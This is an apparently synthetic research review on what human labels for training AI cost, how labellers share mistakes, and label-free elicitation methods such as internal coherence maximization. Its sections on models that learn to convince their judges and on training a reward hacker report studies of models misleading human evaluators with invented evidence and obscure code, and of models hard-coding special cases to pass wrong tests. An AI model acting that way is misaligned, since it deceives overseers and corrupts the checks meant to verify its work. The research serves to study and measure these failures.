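Most experiments so far have used a small model as the weak labeller, so applying their results to people is reasoning by analogy, as Leike (2024) says in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Studies with real labellers are mostly small, but they give some idea of what extra money buys and how often people make the same mistakes.

### What extra money buys

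Simple judgements by crowdworkers are cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports paying about £0.41 for three people to label the same example. Experts cost more, and the price depends heavily on how long each judgement takes. *RAVEL* (2026) reports paying writing experts $10 to score nine texts, or about $1.11 a score. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, and at the top rate a five-minute label costs about $42.

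Experts may also take longer to deliver. The crowdworkers in the sentiment study finished each batch within two days. For *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), 38 experts received $48,700 in total to annotate and clean data. The organisers spread each expert's work over 30 to 60 days to limit mistakes from fatigue.

The advertised price of a label can understate the cost of a usable one. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" was singular or plural. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers discarded so many workers' answers that 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students cost $68.75. The cost per 100 correct labels was $59.82 for crowdworkers and $85.13 for students.

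The crowdworkers were cheaper per correct label, but that measure is a poor guide for training because the developer doesn't know which labels are correct. Coin tosses would produce some correct labels for free, but a model couldn't learn anything from them. The prices imply that the crowdworkers, including those whose answers the researchers discarded, were right about 69% of the time and the students about 81%. If the mistakes were random and each question had two possible answers, then by the (1 − 2η)² rule the equivalent of one clean label cost $2.99 from the crowdworkers and $1.82 from the students. The retained crowdworkers, at 93 cents a label, would match the students only if they were right about 86% of the time.

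More time helps when labellers are short of it. Bowman and colleagues tested people on four-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. People given five minutes per question were right 49% of the time. The published accuracy for a team of people with no time limit is 93.5%.

More time or more people may not help if the labellers lack the knowledge. Bowman and colleagues' participants answered 57% of MMLU exam questions correctly with no time limit. Combining four people's answers, weighted by their confidence, raised this to 66%. The estimate for a committee of experts is 90%, so paying four people instead of one closed only about a quarter of the gap. The participants couldn't search the web, and doing so might have closed more of the gap.

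Hurried labels can be poor value even when each one is cheap. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a QuALITY question was right. The evaluators could see the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers, and they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time. Each judgement earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong, or about $2.40 on average. If the mistakes were random, each label would be worth only 0.02 to 0.03 of a clean one, and the equivalent of a clean label would cost between $70 and $120. At the same hourly rate, half an hour of careful reading would cost about $24. If the reader were right 90% of the time, the equivalent of a clean label would cost $37.

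### Asking people how sure they are

An ordinary label doesn't record the labeller's doubts. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 people to label CIFAR-10 photographs, most of them chosen because earlier labellers had disagreed about them. Each person gave the most likely class and its probability, could do the same for the second most likely, and marked any classes the photograph definitely didn't show. With about six people per photograph, these answers trained classifiers about as well as ordinary labels from 51.

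The detailed answers needed fewer people but more time. Six people took a median of 32 seconds each, or 192 seconds per photograph, while 51 people giving ordinary labels took 1.8 seconds each, or 92 seconds in total. Collins and colleagues estimate that asking six people for just the most likely class and its probability would take 77 seconds, assuming that every part of the answer takes equally long. Classifiers trained on those shorter answers did almost as well, and the difference was within the experiment's margin of error.

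Stated confidence therefore looks most useful when labellers are scarce, as specialists often are. When crowdworkers are plentiful, a developer may do just as well by collecting additional ordinary labels.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

A developer with an answer key can test for shared mistakes by comparing how well labellers agree with each other to how well they agree with the truth. On yes-or-no questions, if two people's mistakes are unrelated, the correlation between their answers should equal the product of their individual correlations with the truth.

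Wen and colleagues also had ten computer science or electronic engineering students judge whether programs were correct, with ten minutes for each program. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth. The correlation between two students' verdicts was 0.63, whereas unrelated mistakes would give 0.49² = 0.24.

The students probably shared mistakes because they checked programs in the same way. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, so most of them would approve a program that failed only on complicated inputs. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). A model trained on such verdicts could easily learn to approve any program that passes those two tests.

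Shared mistakes limit what voting can achieve. If the mistakes of any two people have a correlation of ρ, averaging the verdicts of k people is only as informative as averaging those of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

people whose mistakes are unrelated. For the students, ρ comes to (0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or about 0.51. Three of them are worth about 1.5 independent judges, and a thousand would still be worth fewer than two.

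The crowdworkers in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, who labelled hate speech, seem to have made mistakes much more independently. An expert relabelled 120 of their items without seeing their answers, and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous. The researchers also measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The expert's kappa with individual crowdworkers averaged 0.65, compared with 0.47 between the crowdworkers themselves.

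If the expert was right and kappa behaves like a correlation, crowdworkers whose mistakes were unrelated would have a kappa of 0.65² = 0.42 with each other, which is close to the actual figure. By the formula above, three of these crowdworkers are equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The comparison can't reveal a misconception that the expert shares with the crowd, and agreement without any outside standard is even less informative. The writing experts who worked on *RAVEL* had a kappa of 0.71, but there is no answer key to show whether this reflects good judgement or shared taste.

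### Models that learn to convince their judges

Shared mistakes do more damage when a model trains on human approval, because the model can learn to produce answers that people wrongly accept. This could happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward model. Wen and colleagues used RLHF on QuALITY with two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they used the rule about the two simplest tests as the reward. People then judged outputs from before and after training.

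| Task and reward | Judges' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points while the models' true accuracy hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, people's judgments were only 41.5% accurate, which is worse than chance. Voting would make these labels worse, because a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right only 37% of the time.

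The judges kept up their effort. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the reading model's invented evidence had become more convincing, and the programs had become harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that its judges wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its error was easier to find.

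These results may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories very short during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether the argument was correct. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems.

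Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment.

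In a reply published with the critique's forum version, Wen and colleagues say cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement learning software. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The human evaluations are still good evidence that people can be fooled by a model trained to please a judge who can't check its answers. They are much weaker evidence that RLHF usually produces such a model, although Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists. The two reading experiments give developers a reason not to save money by having labellers skip the source material.

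### Helping non-experts judge

A developer who can't afford experts can give ordinary labellers an AI assistant. Researchers test this kind of help with sandwiching, a design that Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then grade the result.

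Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version on MMLU and QuALITY, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants could question a chatbot with 52 billion weights, which alone scored at most 66% on MMLU and 67% on QuALITY. The last column below shows the calculated accuracy of a four-person vote if the mistakes were unrelated. The calculation assumes that the four people are equally accurate, that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, and that ties are broken at random.

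| Task | One person | Vote of four people | Vote if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, unaided | 57% | 66% | 73% |
| MMLU, with chatbot | 75% | 78% | 92% |
| QuALITY, unaided | 49% | 50% | 62% |
| QuALITY, with chatbot | 77% | 86% | 93% |

On QuALITY, the five-minute limit applied with or without the chatbot, so at the minimum pay of $20 an hour a label cost at most $1.67 in labour either way. At that maximum, the chatbot lowered the cost per correct label from $3.43 to $2.17. The gain for training could be larger. With four options, the factor 1 − 2η becomes 1 − 4η/3, and if mistakes are random, each assisted label is worth almost five times as much as an unaided one. On MMLU, which had no time limit, participants exchanged an average of 10.9 turns with the chatbot per question, so some of the gain probably required extra time.

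But the mistakes may not be random, because everyone consulted the same chatbot. On MMLU, the vote fell 7 points short of the calculated figure without the chatbot and 14 points short with it, as one would expect if the chatbot led several people to the same wrong answer. Each condition had only 100 questions, so the vote figures could easily be off by four or five points. On QuALITY, the unaided vote probably failed because people who hadn't found the relevant part of the story could only guess, and combining guesses doesn't add information.

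High confidence didn't guarantee a correct answer either. When the assisted participants' combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, they were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. A developer who trained only on those labels would still have many wrong answers in the training data.

Bowman and colleagues' participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of using the chatbot worked. Real overseers would lack this advantage. On each task, the results leave out one of the five participants, who did better alone than the chatbot did.

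An assistant can also lead people to the wrong answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions while a human or a language model argued for a right or a wrong answer. The model was more helpful than the human persuaders when it was truthful and more harmful when it was deceptive. The odds of a correct answer were about 4.6 times as high with a truthful model as with a deceptive one, compared with about 2.5 times as high for human persuaders.

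*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a language model was far more persuasive if it had been helpful on earlier questions than if its record was mixed. A human persuader's record made no clear difference. Labellers who use a mostly reliable assistant may therefore stop checking its answers and miss the wrong ones.

Leike describes two attempts at OpenAI to make checking easier. In the first, a model learned to point out bugs in code. People who saw its criticisms were somewhat better at telling working programs from faulty ones, but the difference could have been noise.

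The second attempt trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check. A "sneaky" model tried to get wrong solutions past the checker, which learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately and quickly, so each accurate label took less labour. But the model solved fewer problems than it could have. When the researchers instead trained the model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. That training used correct labels, so bad labels aren't the only reason a model's work becomes harder to judge.

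Leike also points out that sandwiching can't continue indefinitely, because at some point developers won't find any experts who can provide better labels.

### Whether alignment is a data-quality problem

In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022), Jacob Hilton treats data quality as a way of describing outer alignment, the problem of giving a model the right training objective. He argues that developers have solved this problem if their training data correctly favours aligned over unaligned behaviour. In *Position: Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025), Yeh, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers concentrate on algorithms and underestimate the importance of data.

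Much like Casper and colleagues, Hilton distinguishes everyday mistakes, which developers can dilute or correct, from those people make because a task is too hard to judge. The latter are more worrying because they reward a model for deceiving its judges and become more common as models grow more capable.

Hilton warns that everyday mistakes could still be catastrophic, since even a perfect method of supervision fails if people carry it out badly. How to prevent them depends on how many labels training needs. Developers can scrutinise each label if there are only a few, but if there are a great many they have to delegate the work, which means training labellers, checking what they do and guarding against sabotage. Hilton expects larger models to need fewer labels, a possibility Shlegeris also raised. Hilton adds that quality may matter most in the last few rounds of fine-tuning. But learning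 from reward has often taken a huge number of examples, and developers may want to supervise more specialised work directly as models improve.

Commenters on Hilton's post objected to the framing. One argued that perfect data might solve the problem, but developers can't get it, so they have to plan how a model will learn from the data they can get. The commenter compared the framing to calling alignment a cosmic-ray problem because the right cosmic rays hitting a processor would also produce an aligned AI. Another pointed out that data doesn't determine how a model generalizes, since many models can fit the same labels equally well and some will behave badly in new situations. Hilton replied that this second problem is real but separate from outer alignment, and that methods such as debate also need good enough data to work.

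In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues provide some experimental support for the objection. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one. The model did so 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and trained the model on these solutions and the reasoning that preceded them, but without the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before training.

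The reasoning probably taught the model to think about cheating. About a third of the honest solutions had reasoning that included an intention to pass the tests. Cheating fell when the researchers left the instruction in during training. Two other models that already cheated often, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, cheated less after training without the instruction, and less still after training with it.

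Azarbal and colleagues tested only this kind of programming task, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests today. Someone who shares Hilton's view could also reply that the labels were imperfect because they covered only the final program, not the reasoning. Labelling the reasoning too would make each example more expensive, since a labeller would have to read all of it and decide which thoughts the model should learn to repeat.

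## Eliciting with no labels for the task itself

A developer may buy no labels for a hard task because nobody can judge the answers reliably or each judgement costs too much. The model can label the examples itself, or the developer can buy reliable labels for easier questions and hope that they also elicit the model's ability on the hard ones.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which trains a pretrained model on labels that the model itself has chosen. The method looks for labels that fit together. If the labels follow a concept that the model learned in pretraining, such as truth, the model should be able to guess each label from all the others. The score for a labelled set D is

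U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. Each label is hidden in turn, and the model predicts it from a prompt containing the other examples and their labels. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the hidden labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem both marked true. The constant α, usually 50, is the weight on P(D).

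Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one of the first two claims must be true, and exactly one of the last two. The probabilities in the table are invented.

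| Claims marked true | Probability of each label, given the other three | α·P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 90% | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| 1 and 3 | 60% | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| 2 and 3 | 30% | −241 | 0 | −241 |
| All four | 90% | −21 | 4 | −25 |

Marking claims 2 and 3 as true mixes two standards, so the labels don't predict one another. Marking 1 and 3 as true applies one standard, but it reverses the meaning of "harmless", so a pretrained model gives these labels a lower probability. Marking all four claims as true makes the labels easy to predict, and only the contradictions lower its score. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, but the penalty is still small. If the model gave each label a probability of 95%, marking all four as true would get the highest score, −14. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions,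 so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

A thousand yes-or-no labels have far too many combinations to try them all. The search instead builds up the set step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the pair and choose the one with the highest score.
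4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

With these settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. When all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

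### How the model's own labels compare with human ones

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four yes-or-no tasks with Llama 3.1 models. In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether solutions to school math problems are correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether answers to questions about common misconceptions are true. In Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless, and in the last task, it guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote.

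| Task | No training | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | Human or true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one crowdworker per pair) |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (true) |

ICM came within about a point of true labels on three tasks. It did better than crowdworkers' labels on Alpaca, where the correct answer was the majority view of four people.

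People were right about the author's gender only 60% of the time, so the model's own labels elicited an ability that its human labellers lacked. Training on the human labels worked much less well, but this was a weak baseline because there were only 48 human labels for training and they were 53.8% accurate. If the mistakes were random, all 48 together are worth about 0.3 of a clean label under the (1 − 2η)² rule.

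The sets of true labels were also fairly small. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on between 2,000 and 2,600 examples. When they put the labels in a prompt instead, they used as many as would fit, which was 160 for Alpaca. A developer with a larger budget might get more from true labels than these comparisons suggest.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness in the TruthfulQA result. The rule against contradictions used the answer key, because it required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so a model that recognises one of them as wrong must reject the other three. Removing the rule made the results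 only moderately worse, so this leak probably accounts for a small part of the gain.

### A chatbot trained without human preferences

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Because conversations are long, they used a version that replaces the prompt with fine-tuning. It divides the examples into groups, trains a model on the labels of all groups but one, and uses that model to relabel the remaining group. They used the pretrained model to label 5,000 pairs of answers this way, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used the reward model in reinforcement learning.

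The assistant trained without human labels scored about as highly, on average, as one trained with Anthropic's production human labels, when both were graded by a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were of higher quality.

Tests of the reward models give a better idea of how many human labels ICM can replace. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 ICM labels gave an average result 6% better than 512 human labels but worse than 5,000 human labels, so the number of human labels needed to match ICM for this model is somewhere between 512 and 5,000. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM still did slightly better than 5,000 human labels. The forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which describes an earlier version of the work, used only Haiku and reported that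 both the reward model and the assistant did better than versions trained with human supervision.

### A cheaper method

ICM needs a lot of computing because each step checks how predictable every existing label is. Labelling 1,000 examples takes at least 500,000 passes through the model. Shrivastava and colleagues report that labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors. They also couldn't reproduce the published results with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished, and a developer without true labels wouldn't know when to stop.

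They tried a simpler procedure, bootstrapped few-shot labelling:

1. Ask the model to label a random batch of examples, with no examples in the prompt.
2. Put eight of these labelled examples in a prompt, half of them marked true and half false, and have the model label a new batch.
3. Use the new labels in a longer prompt, with 32 or 128 examples, to label the rest.

Labelling 1,000 examples this way takes about 40 minutes with the longest prompts and a few minutes with shorter ones.

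Across GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA, bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and a prompt with many true labels when the labels in each round were also made consistent. Prompts with random labels recovered 53% to 93%. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a point of true labels. Even an example with a wrong label shows the model what kind of question to answer and what form the answer should take, which seems to be most of what it needs on these datasets.

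The original prompts may also have made the untrained models look worse than they were. Each prompt ended with a space, and Llama models tend to predict a number after a space. Removing it slightly improved the untrained models' results and helped prompts with random labels more.

These results raise doubts about which part of ICM accounts for its performance. A mentor of the follow-up experiments, commenting on the forum post about *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, became more sceptical that mutual predictability is essential. Bootstrapping doesn't directly maximise mutual predictability, although labelling each batch in view of earlier labels probably increases it.

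Fine-tuning on true labels outperformed the label-free methods once the training sets were larger. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels improved by about ten points. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger sets of true labels taught the models something new instead of only eliciting what they already knew. They didn't test ICM at this size.

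### Where the missing supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers to a collection of questions as the log probability the model assigns to all the answers together, predicting each one given those before it. ICM maximises a closely related quantity.

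Their main theorem concerns a developer who has N true labels and many unlabelled questions. The developer chooses the set of answers that matches the largest share of the labels after subtracting a penalty:

penalty = √((−2·log₂ p + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the whole set, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose one set has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a less coherent one has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, with δ = 0.05. If N is 1,000, the less coherent set has to match 31 percentage points more of the labels to be chosen. If N is 100,000, it has to match only about three points more. Coherence therefore matters most when labels are scarce, and agreement with the labels can outweigh it when there are enough of them.

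Qiu and colleagues prove that the best worst-case guarantee of this type comes from the probabilities that most closely match how the true answers arise. A pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice, but it may be a poor one for a particular task. Their theorem also requires some labels, and what happens without any depends on a conjecture.

Labels that fit the model's own view can be more useful than their accuracy suggests. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict how people in 13 countries, or supporters of American political parties, answer survey questions. Prompts with ICM labels did as well as prompts with true labels (71.7% against 71.2% for countries, and 81.9% against 81.0% for parties). When the researchers randomly changed ICM labels to make them less coherent while keeping their overall accuracy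 the same, test accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys. Wen and colleagues saw the same effect on their own tasks.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that random errors do less harm than systematic ones, because random errors need many labels to average out and a prompt contains few. ICM's mistakes also tend to be ones the model would have made anyway, so repeating them does little harm, though they can't correct the model either. If a misconception is consistent and the model knows it well, labels that follow it may predict one another as well as true labels do.

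### Which concept the developer wants

Wen and colleagues designed one test that ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", and made that poem the preferred one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing because nothing in the poems or the task description connected the word "sun" with quality, even though the model could recognise the word.

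Labels can supply that connection, and very few may be enough. Suppose a developer's preference could depend on any one of 1,000 unrelated features, each equally likely to favour either poem in a pair. Each correct label rules out about half of the remaining wrong features. After 17 labels, the chance that any wrong feature still fits them all is below 1%. ICM can label any number of poems without identifying the feature the developer has in mind. Clean labels can similarly show which of several weak supervisors to trust.

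A developer who can describe the preference may not need labels to convey it. An instruction to prefer poems about the sun would probably be enough here. Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to provide a task description or written principles, and check that the model interprets them as intended. Many concepts are harder to describe, and a model can label by a criterion other than the one described.

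In the survey experiment, a few labels helped when the model predicted a country's opinions poorly. Mahbub and colleagues ran ICM for the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. They found the question whose label was hardest to predict from the others, replaced that label with the true answer, and ran the search again. They used one such label in each of four cross-validation rounds. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with 42% when the same number of labels went to randomly chosen questions.

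One label can't teach a model what Nigerians think about a range of issues, so it probably steered the search towards a different pattern the model had already learned. The size of the gain is uncertain because Mahbub and colleagues chose the countries for their poor first results and used one fixed random seed, so some of the improvement could be luck in the search.

### Reliable labels for easier questions

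If labels mainly show which concept the developer wants, they may not have to come from the hard task. Easy-to-hard generalization means training a model on questions that people can label reliably and having it do well on harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measure it by the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

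All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the questions used for training. If a model scores 50% untrained, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, SGR is 8/10, or 80%. The formula resembles PGR, but its baseline is the untrained strong model instead of a weak supervisor.

Hase and colleagues used questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge, and defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. When they prompted Llama 2 70B with eight or ten examples, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. High-school questions worked about as well as college questions for eliciting answers to college questions.

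They also compared easy and hard labels on a fixed budget. When a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, spending the money on easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not. In another test, hard labels cost no more but were wrong twice as often. Easy labels then gave better results on college science and mathematics when at least 10% of them, and so at least 20% of the hard labels, were wrong. The advantage of easy labels could be much larger in code security, where a simple flaw may take minutes to judge and a subtle one may take days.

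The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science questions in the prompt and 57% with third-grade ones. No fine-tuning run used more than 160 examples, so these experiments don't compare easy labels with a large set of hard ones. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

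Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used thousands of language models' answers to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, then split each dataset into ten levels. Fine-tuning on one level helped less on levels further from it, and some models ended up worse than before training.

Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as hard. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty have little to do with which questions are hard for models. A set that is easy for people may therefore contain many questions that are hard for a model, which would help it generalize. For a labelling budget, human difficulty matters more, because it determines what a label costs and how often it is wrong. Kordi and colleagues also trained models that had already learned to follow instructions, so there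 was probably less left for a few examples to elicit.

### When truth isn't the most obvious pattern

Standard benchmarks may overstate how well both approaches would work in practice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that label-free methods can pick up whatever feature is most prominent instead of what the model knows. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on data where truth was harder to isolate.

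They used bootstrapped prompts instead of ICM because the prompts had given similar accuracy with much fewer resources. Most of the other methods were probes of the model's internal activity. One such probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in that activity along which a statement and its opposite get confident, opposite scores. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

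In the first test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The prompt added that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy most because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

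Stating the task clearly didn't prevent methods from producing labels for a different concept. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. When it asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness.

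In the second test, the methods had to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Security data is often heavily unbalanced, and bootstrapping handles such data badly because it puts equal numbers of each label in the prompt. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sequences are malicious, and a model catches all 10 but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It flags 109 sequences, of which 99 are safe, so most of the examples labelled malicious in the next prompt will actually be safe.

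Canavan and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the methods ranked malicious sequences above safe ones. When at least 99% of the training data was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, even though it was trained on comparisons of numbers. With the 8-billion-weight model, the probe reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data. Imbalance didn't always hurt. On mathematics solutions, CCS did about as well or better when every training example was wrong, but much worse when every one was right.

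The third test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the mathematics. This share would approach 100% if the opinions all got the same intermediate score, and 50% if the method treated both kinds of statement alike. It was below 60% for every method without true labels for the task, even though some had an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics alone. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics.

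### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would track truth even if the most obvious one didn't. Each probe's vote counted for or against a statement depending on whether the probe usually agreed with the others. In another version, probes that did well on the easy labelled questions counted more.

The second remedy was to train a single probe on both the easy labels and the unlabelled hard examples. The unlabelled examples should reveal which concepts are prominent in the hard task, and the easy labels should rule out the wrong ones.

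Neither remedy worked reliably. Some combinations of probes did not pick up political leaning when the target was factual correctness, but they still confused toxicity with sexual explicitness. None of the combined methods exceeded an AUC of 0.75 on the command data when at least 99% of it was safe, so adding unlabelled examples to the easy labels seems to have made the larger model's probe worse. The remedies also stayed below 60% on the mixture of mathematics and politics.

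These experiments didn't cover fine-tuning, and some of the data was artificial, especially the mixture of school mathematics and political opinions. So the results may not apply to every version of ICM, but they do show that a method can do well on a standard benchmark and fail on data with different patterns.

Canavan and colleagues worry that such failures may go unnoticed, because a developer who uses these methods usually has no true labels to test them on. If experts can produce hard labels, even slowly, a small test set would expose a large failure. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a method is right 90% of the time or only 60%. With reliable labels on 50 random examples, the developer can accept the method if it gets at least 39 right. This rule gives the wrong verdict less than 1% of the time in either case. At five hours a label, the test would take 250 hours of expert work.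 If nobody can judge the task, the developer can't run this test and has to rely on results from tasks that people can judge.
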